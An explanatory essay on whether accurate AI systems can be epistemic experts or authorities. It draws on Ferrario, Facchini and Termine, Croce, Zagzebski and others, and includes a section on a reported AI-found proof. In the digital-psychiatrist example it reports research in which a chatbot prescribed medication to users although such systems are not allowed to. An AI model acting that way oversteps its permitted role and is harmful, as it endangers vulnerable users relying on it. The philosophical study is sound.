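# Are AI Systems Experts or Authorities? The Argument of Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine

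## What makes someone an expert or an authority, and why AI seems to qualify

Social epistemology, a branch of philosophy, studies how people get knowledge from one another. One of its long-standing questions is how much to trust someone who knows more than you do. Patients believe doctors and doctors believe radiologists, usually without being able to check their reasoning, and few people think this unreasonable. Machine-learning systems are programs that learn to make predictions from large numbers of examples. They raise a new version of the question, which is whether a doctor must believe a system that predicts disease better than the doctor does.

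Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that even an accurate AI system cannot be an expert. In their view, a hybrid of human and machine can become one. Such a hybrid emerges when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking.

The same three also wrote a workshop paper, *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (2024). Its title page lists Ferrario at the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine and at ETH Zurich, Facchini at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, and Termine at the Lugano institute and at EPFL in Lausanne. Their argument about expertise first came out on 4 September 2023 as a working paper, *Experts or Authorities?* (2023), on the SSRN repository. The journal *Minds and Machines* published *Experts or Authorities?* in 2024 (volume 34,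 issue 3, article 30). The two abstracts are almost the same, but the working paper's has an extra sentence suggesting that future AI systems might have a form of epistemic authority ("epistemic" means related to knowledge, belief and understanding).

### From accuracy to obligation

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine oppose the view that some AI systems predict so accurately that they are experts, or authorities over the people they outperform. On this view, people have an epistemic obligation (an obligation about what to believe) to rely on the predictions of such systems.

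Two philosophers, Bjerring and Busch, set out all three steps for medicine in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2020). They argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion that a specialist in MRI scans would form, because the specialist knows more about the field, diagnoses more reliably and predicts more accurately. If an AI system beats the specialist on each of those counts, then for the same reasons the specialist should follow the system, which now plays "the expert role". So doctors who know of such a system should, other things being equal, bring their verdicts into line with it.

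The system in this argument is hypothetical, but Bjerring and Busch cite results that make it plausible. In one study, a program distinguishing radiation damage from a returning brain tumour got 12 of 15 cases right, against 7 and 8 for two expert neuroradiologists. In another, a program referring patients with retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. Bjerring and Busch also report that the gap in the retinal study shrank considerably once the clinicians could use the patient histories and notes they normally work with. Those studies date from 2016 and 2018, and the hypothesis has become more plausible since. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, opens by stating that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts.

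Bjerring and Busch expect AI systems to become more knowledgeable than doctors because a machine can scan thousands of documents a second and could eventually base its verdicts on all the medical evidence available in a domain. This is a thin notion of knowledge, since it concerns how much evidence goes into a verdict and leaves open whether anything in the system understands how the evidence fits together. Much of the later dispute is about whether such understanding matters.

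Bjerring and Busch think other considerations can override the obligation they derive, and they devote most of their paper to arguing that it conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient decide together from shared information. A doctor who cannot follow how a system works can tell the patient little about why it gave its result.

### A threshold and a relation

Expertise and authority are different, though they are treated as interchangeable in the second step. An expert is someone whose competence in a field passes a high threshold, regardless of who is asking. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than a particular person to answer some question that the person should give its word special weight. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, adds that the gap has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority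 for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority also varies with the subject and can end, as when a pupil catches up with a teacher.

Croce gives an example of authority without expertise in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*. A grandmother, Loren, explains to her grandson how fish breathe. She has only a vague grasp of zoology and would not meet any threshold for expertise in it, but the boy knows nothing about the subject and does well to believe her.

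For the reverse case, Croce imagines Shyler, a chemist who makes discoveries and publishes them but works in near isolation and is poor at explaining things to outsiders. Shyler is clearly an expert, but whether she is an authority for a curious neighbour depends on the definition. She is if an authority only has to be far better placed than the other person. Jäger also offers a fuller definition, which requires that the authority be able and prepared to help the person find out what they want to know, and that the person correctly believe this. Shyler does not meet this definition. Two equally good cardiologists are a less contestable example. Both are experts, but neither is an authority for the other because neither is better placed. In a later work, *Experts, Epistemic Authorities, and the Problem of Public Exposure*, Croce (2025) traces the difference between experts and authorities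 to two activities that every community of knowers depends on, producing knowledge and spreading it, and argues that being good at one does not make someone good at the other.

Some philosophers hold an even less demanding view, on which a source is an authority for anyone who believes it to be much better placed, even if the belief is false. AI systems easily meet this condition. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that several authors expect clinicians to treat medical AI, especially opaque systems, as an authority and to feel compelled to follow it. But the three-step argument cannot rest on this view, because it starts from a system's actual accuracy rather than its reputation.

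Given this distinction, Bjerring and Busch's phrase "the expert role" seems to be the wrong label. In their comparison, the system is to the specialist what the specialist is to the general practitioner. That comparison involves no threshold, so it describes an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the popular comparison between AI and human experts on the same reading. They argue that it is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority, not that AI is an expert.

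### What the threshold measures

Whether an AI system could also be an expert depends on what expertise is, and the two most relevant accounts give different answers.

The older account comes from Alvin Goldman. In *Experts*, an essay that Ferrario and colleagues cite, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs about a field and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Knowing more than other people is not enough, since they may know very little. An expert must also reach an absolute level of knowledge, although Goldman admits that it is hard to say where that level lies. A 2018 version requires more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people have, plus a very substantial number of true ones, and ties expertise to what experts can do for laypeople.

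AI seems to qualify on an account like this. Engineers test a diagnostic system on scans that were absent from its training data, so a high score means it succeeded on new questions. *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic* paraphrases Goldman's second condition as the ability to apply what one knows to other situations and rationally predict their outcomes, which is close to what a predictive model is built to do. The main obstacle is the word "belief", since anyone who doubts that a program believes things will doubt that it has a fund of true beliefs. A defender can reply that stored information serves the same purpose if it reliably yields the right answers.

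Croce starts from Goldman's account and makes two changes. The first is to replace true belief with understanding, by which Croce means grasping the systematic connections within a body of information. Croce supports this change with the example of Denny, a ski instructor with a remarkable memory, who learns the answers to 10,000 physiology questions by heart to help his brother cheat in an exam. Denny now has more true beliefs about physiology than most people do, but he is obviously not an expert. He cannot fit these answers into a wider picture, draw inferences from one to another, or tell which ones matter. Croce calls these dimensions breadth, depth and significance.

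Denny is a good counterexample to measuring expertise by counting true beliefs, but a weaker one to Goldman's 2001 definition, which can exclude him more simply because he cannot answer question 10,001. Croce would attribute that failure at least partly to Denny's lack of understanding, and for a human being this is surely right. A diagnostic system is a harder case because it does well on question 10,001. The example therefore does not by itself show that such a system falls short, and anyone who wants to show this has to argue that understanding is more than reliable success with new questions.

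Croce's second change is to hold that an expert's job is to advance the field. Goldman in 2018, and David Coady before him, held that it is to help laypeople with problems they could not solve alone. Each job calls for its own set of intellectual virtues, and Croce lists some for each but says both lists are incomplete.

- Novice-oriented abilities let a person respond well to someone who depends on them for knowledge. They include sensitivity to what the novice needs and to what the novice can already follow, intellectual generosity, intellectual empathy, and "maieutic" ability, the Socratic knack of asking questions that lead people to work things out for themselves.
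- Research-oriented abilities let a person use what they understand to find and face new problems. They include thoroughness, perseverance, courage, self-scrutiny, creativity, open-mindedness, curiosity and autonomy.

Croce ties expertise to research-oriented abilities because of people like Loren and Shyler. If the capacity to help laypeople made someone an expert, the grandmother would wrongly count as one and the chemist would wrongly be excluded. The capacity to advance a field classifies both correctly. Croce requires these abilities in addition to understanding because understanding alone does not guarantee that capacity. A person may understand a subject thoroughly and still lack the curiosity to ask good questions about it or the perseverance to pursue them.

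The drawback of Croce's account is its demanding standard. Croce discusses a distinguished scholar who keeps her memory and understanding after a car accident but can no longer do research. Taken literally, the account implies that she is no longer an expert, which many people would find hard to accept. A radiologist who reads scans superbly but has never had a research idea poses the same problem. Croce limits the account to intellectual expertise and sets aside practical expertise, or competence at a task, but reading scans seems to involve both. This matters for the comparison with AI systems, because a test that excludes them is less impressive if it also excludes many of the doctors they compete with.

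Accounts like Croce's belong to virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise by the knower's intellectual abilities and character. Ferrario and colleagues draw on this tradition when they deny that AI systems are experts.

### Why an authority's word might replace one's own reasons

The last step of the argument, from superiority to obligation, has its strongest support in the work of Linda Zagzebski, whose book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) has shaped much of the debate. Her pre-emption thesis holds that when a person learns that an authority believes something, the authority's belief is a reason to believe it too, and this reason replaces the person's other reasons on the question rather than being added to them. Jäger separates two demands in this thesis, which are to adopt the authority's view and to stop basing one's belief on one's own reasons, even where they support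 the same view. A person need not forget those reasons or pretend they do not exist. The deference is also conditional. If a formerly sensible doctor one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority.

Zagzebski's main argument, which she adapts from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, is about track records. An authority, by definition, gets questions of the relevant kind right more often than the person consulting it. Someone who always adopts its verdict will therefore make mistakes only as often as the authority does, while someone who adopts it only some of the time will do worse. Suppose a doctor usually follows a more accurate system on a yes-or-no diagnosis but occasionally goes with her own reading. Her reading changes the outcome only when she and the system disagree, and across all their disagreements the system is right more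 often than she is. If she overrides it more or less at random among those disagreements, she will correct some mistakes but introduce more.

The argument depends on that "if". If the doctor can tell which of the system's verdicts are likely to be wrong, because she has seen something in the patient that the system had no data on, then overriding those verdicts could work better than always obeying. Critics of pre-emption object on this point, among others.

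Lange calls the thesis "AI Preemptionism" when it is applied to machines, but rejects it in favour of weighing a system's output together with one's own reasons. Part of the thesis's appeal is that some AI systems have better records than any human authority. Lange adds that they do not tire, can improve much faster than a person builds expertise, and work free of social and economic pressure. The last point is doubtful, because companies with products to sell build and train most AI systems.

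Bjerring and Busch make a weaker demand than Zagzebski does. They want doctors to align their verdicts with the system's, other things being equal, but do not say that doctors must set aside their own reasons. Both their comparison and the track-record argument require only that the system does better than the person consulting it, which is a matter of authority, not expertise. If either argument is sound, a doctor could accept the whole case against AI expertise and still have to follow the system, so Ferrario and colleagues have to address authority as well.

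## The argument that AI systems are not experts

According to the abstract of *Experts or Authorities?*, accurate AI systems are not experts because expertise requires "a relation with understanding" that they do not have and intellectual abilities that they do not show. The argument has five steps.

1. An expert in a field must understand it.
2. AI systems do not have understanding.
3. An expert must also have certain intellectual abilities, such as curiosity and perseverance.
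4. AI systems do not have these abilities.
5. AI systems are therefore not experts, however accurate they are.

Failing either requirement would be enough to disqualify an AI system as an expert, so someone who wants to show that it is one has to show that it meets both. In later work, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine cite Croce for the two requirements. Their own contribution is the claim that AI systems fail to meet them.

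How plausible this argument is depends on the kind of system. The abstract refers to machine-learning systems with high predictive accuracy, which fits programs that classify scans. IBME's *New Publication*, an announcement from Ferrario's institute in Zurich, extends the denial to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program that looks for bone fractures takes an image and reports whether it finds one. It cannot explain why one fracture heals badly and another heals well, and nothing it does resembles curiosity. A language model answers follow-up questions, gives reasons and asks questions of its own. Ferrario and colleagues remark in their workshop paper that users are arguably less likely to attribute a false role to a fracture detector than to a language model. But the flexibility that increases this risk with language models also makes it harder to show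 that they understand nothing.

### Why word prediction might rule out understanding

In the workshop paper, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that AI systems are not experts because language models, in essence, "autocomplete their responses based on stochastic computations". Their *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the mechanism more fully. A model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), uses patterns in its training texts to calculate which token is most likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the process. Ferrario and colleagues call what designers built the model to do its techno-function. Socio-functions are the uses people find for a thing in a social setting. A chair's techno-function is to support a seated person, but people also use chairs to block doors. Playing a psychiatrist is a socio-function of a language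 model, and they think problems arise when people credit the model with a role that its techno-function cannot support.

This account explains what a model computes but leaves open what the model can do. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet they are also capable of number theory. Similarly, predicting the next word of a physiology textbook may require something that works like a grasp of physiology. Calling the model "autocomplete" does not settle whether it does. Ferrario and colleagues also acknowledge that current chatbots often do more than predict words in one pass. Their developers train them on human feedback, have them write out intermediate steps, and let them use other programs to search the web or do calculations.

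The workshop paper's claim that language models do not understand their users' queries also falls short of showing that they lack expertise, which requires understanding of a subject. A psychiatrist with poor Italian may misunderstand a patient in Lugano and still be an expert in psychiatry. The 2025 paper makes the broader claim that these systems cannot achieve genuine understanding at all, but it cites the 2024 article and Croce for support.

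*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support. It compares how six language models, experts and other people evaluated news outlets. The models often matched the experts, but the results suggest that the models may have relied on word associations and statistical regularities instead of reasoning about context or applying standards. Loru and colleagues call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Ferrario and colleagues would predict such good verdicts with little reasoning behind them. However, the study covers only one task, and Loru and colleagues say only that the models "may" work this way.

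### The digital psychiatrist

The workshop paper gives the example of a person with depression who uses a chatbot designed only for therapeutic support. The person treats it as a "digital psychiatrist" and, after a few good exchanges, also comes to see it as empathetic, caring and accepting. Ferrario and colleagues call this a social misattribution, because the role requires abilities that the chatbot does not have. It lacks genuine understanding, conscientiousness, intellectual curiosity and perseverance, so it cannot be an expert in psychiatry. It also cannot prescribe medication and does not follow a professional code of conduct. The person now expects advice based on deep expertise and a real willingness to help, and is vulnerable to manipulation and bad recommendations. The paper cites research in which ChatGPT-3.5 prescribed medication to people with anxiety or depression, although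 such systems are not allowed to.

In the 2025 version of the example, the designers instead built the chatbot to provide psychiatric support and recommend therapy, so they and the user largely agree on its role. The user mistakes a convincing performance for real competence, and a clearer statement of the designers' intentions would not correct this error. Ferrario and colleagues add that language models lack the abilities Croce thinks a person needs to help novices, such as intellectual generosity and empathy.

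Some items on these lists don't bear on expertise. A psychiatrist who retires and gives up her licence can no longer prescribe, but she still knows as much psychiatry as before. Empathy and generosity matter for helping laypeople, but on Croce's account an expert can be bad at that. Without these items, the case against the chatbot's expertise rests only on understanding and the three intellectual virtues, as in the original argument.

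Ferrario and colleagues compare AI systems to a human teacher. Mr X, a school entomology teacher and amateur clarinettist, has to teach a course on the history of music. He reads some books over the summer, but not enough. His confidence, reputation and vague but credible answers convince the students that he is an expert. The comparison is a good warning against judging expertise by manner, since chatbots are fluent and sound confident. But Mr X is not an expert because he does not know enough about the history of music, and a student who checked his answers would discover this. The dispute is about AI systems whose answers prove correct when people check them.

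In their 2025 paper, Ferrario and colleagues also describe how users come to make the mistake. They start from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett thought this legitimate for anything whose behaviour it explains reliably, including a machine, and held that it does not commit anyone to the existence of those beliefs and desires. Ferrario and colleagues worry that users go from talking as if a system had some capability to acting as if it did, and end up believing that it does. This is a plausible account of how someone might come to trust a chatbot too much. But the belief is mistaken only if the system lacks the capability, so the account cannot show that the system lacks understanding.

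### Understanding as ability and as achievement

One way to test for understanding is to define it by what someone who understands can do. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Michael Stuart, a philosopher at the University of York, discusses a proposal of this kind by Barman, Caron, Claasen and de Regt. They measure how well a person or machine understands a phenomenon by whether the person or machine has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence, and can correctly infer what would happen if things were different.

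A fracture detector fails this test because it produces no explanations. So even on an account favorable to machines, the kind of system that Bjerring and Busch had in mind is not an expert. Language models do much better. Stuart grants that they may already be able to produce explanations and draw the required inferences, depending on how broad a range of inferences the test requires. It is less certain that they meet the requirement of a representation, because some philosophers deny that the algorithms scientists use represent anything.

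Stuart nevertheless rejects the proposal, arguing that understanding requires more than abilities. Someone with perfect eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly weaker eyesight but does not understand more as a result. A radiologist who can spot a tumour on an X-ray does understand something, because she learned to do it through deliberate practice and controls how she does it. Stuart calls such learned and controlled abilities skills. People have "pragmatic understanding" of something when they have the skills to work with it successfully in pursuit of their goals, and are responsible for having gained those skills, so that they deserve praise. Stuart also argues that grasping an explanation, or seeing how the parts of a subject depend on one another, often takes such skills, especially in science.

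On this account AI systems have no pragmatic understanding, and in many cases, especially in science, they cannot have the other kinds either. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. Stuart's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but is not aware of what a protein is, or even of what space is. This gives Ferrario and colleagues a better argument than the remark about autocomplete, because it explains why impressive results might not amount to understanding.

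The argument has two weak points. Stuart accepts the view of most philosophers of AI that AI systems cannot be responsible for anything, without trying to prove it. The works cited for that view date from 2007 to 2020, before ChatGPT's release.

The other weak point is that responsibility seems to explain who deserves credit, not who understands. Suppose a medical student wakes up with a complete grasp of how the kidneys work because of a freak event in her brain. She can explain it, apply it to new patients and correct her textbook. She deserves no praise, but it would be odd to say that she does not understand kidneys. Stuart allows for understanding without praise, but the exceptions do not cover her. They apply only to very easy tasks, such as learning a new traffic sign, and to skills people take for granted, such as a scientist's ability to read.

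Stuart defends the responsibility requirement by arguing that calculators, telescopes and particle colliders have abilities far beyond ours, yet it seems wrong to credit them with an intellectual achievement. But none of them can explain anything or work out what would happen if things were different, so the three-part test already excludes them. Without the responsibility requirement, we would have to investigate whether a given language model understands a given field, and the answer may vary by model and field.

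### Is curiosity a motive?

Virtue epistemologists disagree about what an intellectual virtue is. Some count any stable quality that reliably leads to the truth, while others require a character trait that includes a motive, so a curious person has to want to know things. If curiosity includes a motive, the claim that AI systems lack curiosity depends on whether they want anything. If it is a pattern of behaviour, a system is curious when it looks for gaps in what it knows and follows them up, whatever goes on inside it.

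Stuart takes a distinction from the philosopher Carlotta Pavese that supports the view that virtues need more than ability. Someone can be a good chef and still order takeaway every night, but a person who always decides against helping others is hardly charitable. Someone with a virtue is disposed to exercise it. By this standard, a chatbot that does nothing until a user prompts it does not seem curious, even if it then asks excellent questions. However, this inactivity is partly due to how companies deploy chatbots, and engineers can build systems that keep working without prompts.

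Some researchers want to go further. Krenn, a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, and a co-author argue for translating curiosity, surprise, creativity and understanding into objectives that a computer can calculate and that are not modelled on humans. *Virtues for AI* notes that work on artificial virtue has been almost entirely about morality, and argues for extending it to intellectual virtues. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) treats epistemic virtue in AI as a set of behaviours, starting with honesty and truthfulness. It also reports that leading models often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and tend to be overconfident. This would count against them on any reading of self-scrutiny, one of the abilities on Croce's list, but the studies the paper cites for overconfidence date from 2020 to 2023.

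Croce requires these abilities for the sake of advancing a field, which favours the behavioural reading. A biologist might have no love of knowledge and work only to outdo a rival, yet ask good questions and pursue them for twenty years. She would advance her field as much as a colleague with purer motives, and few people would deny that she is an expert. If her motives do not matter, it is hard to see why a machine's should. The abstract of *Experts or Authorities?* also fits this reading because it refers to abilities that AI systems do not "manifest", though that claim can become false as the systems change.

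### A theorem found by an AI system

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The claimed proof is a hard case for anyone who ties expertise to advancing a field.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits (0s and 1s) and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while no other bit has an influence above 0.02. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least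 a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree.

When a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading influential bits one at a time until none is left and the polynomial hardly varies. This does not take many readings if there is always an influential bit to read. So a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits the number of readings, not total computing time.

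PSI's system ran on instances of an unreleased Anthropic model and produced a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that some specialists and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture, and that people would very likely have proved it given some more years. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August studied the proof and told PSI that it extends several lines of earlier work and combines them "in a rather magical way".

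Later that month, Aaronson described further AI successes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026): proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and a proof that settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

If an expert is someone who can advance a field, PSI's system looks like one. It resembles Croce's isolated chemist, whose discoveries make her an expert although she is poor at explaining them. Its three days of work and its later improvements also look like perseverance, at least as a pattern of behaviour. Advancing a field cannot be enough to make something an expert, since telescopes have advanced astronomy and AlphaFold has advanced biology. But PSI's system produced a proof, which, unlike a telescope's images or AlphaFold's predictions, gives reasons that specialists can follow and learn from.

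Ferrario and colleagues published their papers before this proof appeared. The replies that follow are a reconstruction of what they could say.

They could point out that the system did not choose its problem. Aaronson and Ambainis posed the conjecture, and people at PSI decided what to work on next. Curiosity and autonomy are on Croce's list, and judging which questions are worth pursuing is a large part of research. This is a real limitation, but it does not separate the system very sharply from human experts. The graduate students who devoted themselves to the conjecture were also working on someone else's problem. Unlike the system, they chose it, but a student who solved it after being assigned it by a supervisor would also have a strong claim to expertise.

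Ferrario, Facchini and Termine could also point to the people around the system. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort, and PSI built the software that directs the model. Aaronson does not know how much that software contributed relative to the model. The proof also builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Perhaps the expert is the people and machines together, which would fit the three authors' view that expertise can belong to such a hybrid. But every mathematician builds on earlier ideas, and PSI credits the system with finding the proof. This reply works only if the people supplied the understanding, and they would not have done that just by starting the run and owning the computers.

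One could also accept that PSI's system made a discovery but deny that it is an expert. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that making a discovery does not depend on competence, awareness of one's own thinking or general understanding. If they are right, the system could have discovered the proof without understanding it. But this raises a problem for Croce's account, which requires experts to have understanding and research abilities because these enable people to advance a field. If a system can repeatedly advance a field without them, the requirements need some other justification.

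Ferrario and colleagues could still say that PSI's system found its proof without understanding it, just as Lean can check a proof without understanding it. But the proof combines so many lines of work that it is hard to believe the system found it by blind search, and "autocomplete" is a poor description when there was no existing proof to complete. If a graduate student had written the same proof, nobody would doubt that she understood the subject. Ferrario and colleagues would say that the system is different because it is not aware of what it is doing, or not responsible for it, which is Stuart's view. No theorem that an AI system proved could then refute their conclusion. But no failure of performance could support it either, and they would have to argue that awareness or responsibility is part of expertise.

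## Whether an AI system can be an authority without being an expert

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine are less definite about authority than about expertise. The working paper's abstract included a sentence about future authority that cited recent progress in language models. They dropped that sentence when they published *Experts or Authorities?*, whose abstract attributes authority only to a hybrid of human and machine.

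However, they do not seem to have given up the idea. In its announcement of the published article, IBME writes that AI can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts". This claim goes further than the working paper's abstract because it covers present systems as well as future ones. But the institute does not explain what makes the authority weak or which contexts it means.

In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) interpret Ferrario, Facchini and Termine more strictly, citing them among those who deny that AI tools are agents that can hold expertise or authority. On this reading, AI tools are not epistemic agents because they do not understand anything, and understanding requires the ability to recognise that something is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. If only an agent can be an authority, AI tools cannot have authority of any strength.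 They could have weak authority only if a source can have it without being an agent.

One way to fill in the idea is to use Croce's list of novice-oriented abilities. A language model can do some of what these abilities are for, such as explaining how kidneys work to a ten-year-old and then differently to a nurse, while a program that only reports fractures cannot. This would explain why the working paper's abstract singled out language models. "Weak" would then mean that the system gives some of the help an authority does, but without the generosity or empathy behind it.

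"Weak" could also describe how much weight a system's answers should get. In *Curb your enthusiasm* (Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, 2024), a medical ethicist and a technology enthusiast argue about language models in a bar. The ethicist grants that the models are good at retrieving information and can identify ethical problems, but compares them to actors improvising from a script that may or may not be true. The enthusiast eventually proposes that medical students compare the models' answers with those of medical ethicists, and the ethicist does not object. Students who do this use the models without deferring to them.

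These two interpretations give different results for a very accurate fracture detector. If weak authority is about helping novices, the detector has none, but if it is about how much a verdict should count, the detector may have more than a chatbot does.

### Whether being better placed is enough

In his 2025 article *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, Rico Hauswald discusses a simple argument against AI authority. According to this argument, an authority in a field knows or understands much more about it than novices do, but language models know and understand nothing, so they are not authorities. In response, Hauswald proposes revising the standard view of authority so that it can include language models.

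On belief-based accounts of authority, which Lange illustrates with Goldman's 2018 paper, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. On functionalist accounts such as Hauswald's, it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange favours the functionalist side and points to several similarities between AI systems and human authorities. AI systems already give useful information and advice. Some miss fewer real cases and raise fewer false alarms than people in their area. They find patterns that no human could, so their users relate to them roughly as laypeople relate to experts. People often cannot follow an AI system's reasoning, just as patients often cannot follow their doctor's.

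None of this shows that AI systems have beliefs or intend to communicate anything. Lange still finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject any account of authority that requires beliefs. Some people would instead conclude that AI systems are not authorities.

Philosophers often argue in this way. Croce's ski instructor, for example, is meant to make us reject a definition of expertise. But almost everyone agrees that the ski instructor is not an expert, whereas the two sides dispute whether AI systems are authorities. Someone who holds a belief-based account can say that people consult AI systems much as they consult authorities, and that the intuition that these systems are authorities reflects only this similarity.

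Lange's definition of authority, which is Jäger's fuller one, creates a further difficulty because it requires an authority to be prepared to help. A fracture detector is prepared to help only in the sense that a torch is prepared to give light. If that is enough, the requirement makes no difference to what counts as an authority. Otherwise, the detector fails Lange's own definition, however accurate it is.

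Functionalists must also account for simple instruments. A very reliable kitchen thermometer is in a much better position than a cook's finger to tell whether a roast is done. Yet, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes, people do not usually treat calculators, clocks or measuring instruments as epistemic authorities as they do doctors. A functionalist can accept that thermometers are authorities about temperature, which makes authority a much less impressive status. Or they can add a condition that thermometers fail and AI systems meet. Breadth is one candidate, because a language model can answer questions on thousands of subjects. But requiring breadth would exclude the fracture detector, the kind of system for which the evidence of superiority is clearest.

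It may not matter much to the doctor which option is right. The track-record argument also works for thermometers. A cook who overrules an accurate thermometer at random will ruin more roasts than one who always goes by it. People can rely on a source without treating it as an authority, and *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes this point even about human experts. So if a system diagnoses more accurately than a doctor, the doctor has a good reason to use its diagnoses, whatever we call the system. Even if AI systems lack authority in a demanding sense, Ferrario and colleagues can reject the obligation that Bjerring and Busch derive only if they explain why superior accuracy does not create it by itself.

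Lange's standard for authority is demanding in a different way. A system must show sustained accuracy in its field, come with a way to keep checking its reliability, and let users notice when they should stop trusting it. Lange thinks that few current systems meet these requirements easily, and that the closest are narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results. Lange also cites a 2023 study in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. The working paper's abstract, by contrast, linked the prospect of authority to language models.

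### Accountability

If a doctor tells a patient that a mole is harmless, the patient can ask why, complain if the answer was careless, and perhaps sue. No one can hold a program to account in these ways. Some philosophers think this difference undermines AI authority even if the program is right more often than the doctor.

Many people think that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. If so, there is a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and no human is clearly to blame. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue that, for the same reasons, machines cannot be held to account for the epistemic value of their outputs, which creates a "testimony gap". On their view, a machine's apparent assertions can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

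This requirement seems too strong if it means that somebody must vouch for each output. Suppose a hiker finds an old thermometer in a hut, tests it in melting ice and boiling water, and gets readings of 0 and 100 degrees. The hiker now has good reason to believe its readings, although the maker is long dead and nobody else knows it is there. Sparrow et al. could fairly reply that the hiker has taken responsibility by testing it, but this makes the requirement easy to meet. A hospital that tests a diagnostic system and stands by the results would also meet it, and its doctors could then rely on the system.

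*Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, a study of trainee mathematics teachers, uses a similar standard. Because AI systems produce fluent text without being accountable for it, the researchers counted a trainee's reliance on AI as warranted only if the trainee could give an independent reason for it. This is sensible for a lesson plan, which a trainee can evaluate. Requiring a doctor to have an independent reason to accept each diagnosis would work badly, because the system is most useful when it detects something that the doctor cannot. An independent reason to trust the system in general, such as a good clinical trial, seems enough.

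Accountability matters more when nobody can check the track record. A patient cannot check a surgeon's results on 500 earlier patients, but knows that the surgeon could lose a licence and a reputation, which is some evidence of care. AI systems do not have these incentives, though the companies that sell them do. When results are slow or hard to measure, this is a reason to give an AI system's answer less weight than a human's, unless the system's accuracy is already well established.

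Ferrario and colleagues would probably have some sympathy with the objection. They count the lack of a code of conduct against the chatbot in their digital psychiatrist example, and their workshop paper lists mistakenly attributing accountability among the risks of misjudging a language model's role.

### Causes and correlations in medicine

Kerasidou and Kerasidou ask what an AI system can claim to know, rather than what kind of agent it is. They start from Dylan Popowicz's account of authority in medicine, in which authority comes from a method of inquiry and not from the person who uses it. A doctor's word has authority because the doctor knows how to take part in a practice that is good at finding the truth. The doctor can tell a patient what counts as a good reason and how strong the evidence is, and so help the patient decide which treatment is right for them.

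According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou, machine learning is a different practice from traditional medical science, which forms and tests hypotheses to find causes and general laws. A machine-learning system starts with a large amount of data and looks for correlations, which need not hold outside the setting that the data came from. They conclude that, as long as medicine still aims to explain why something is so as well as to establish that it is so, AI cannot be an authority in medicine and should be one of the doctor's tools.

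The philosopher Alex London objects that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works, so their recommendations can be as opaque and as reliant on association as a program's. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps in understanding, for example with randomised controlled trials, instead of accepting them. Settling for whatever works would mean acting on practical reasons, not epistemic ones.

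The reply does not quite answer London. A randomised trial can show that lithium causes patients to improve, but it does not explain why. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves report that evidence-based medicine ranks trials as the strongest evidence and reasoning about mechanisms as the weakest. By that standard, a diagnostic system that improves patients' health in a randomised trial has excellent support, even if nobody can say how it works.

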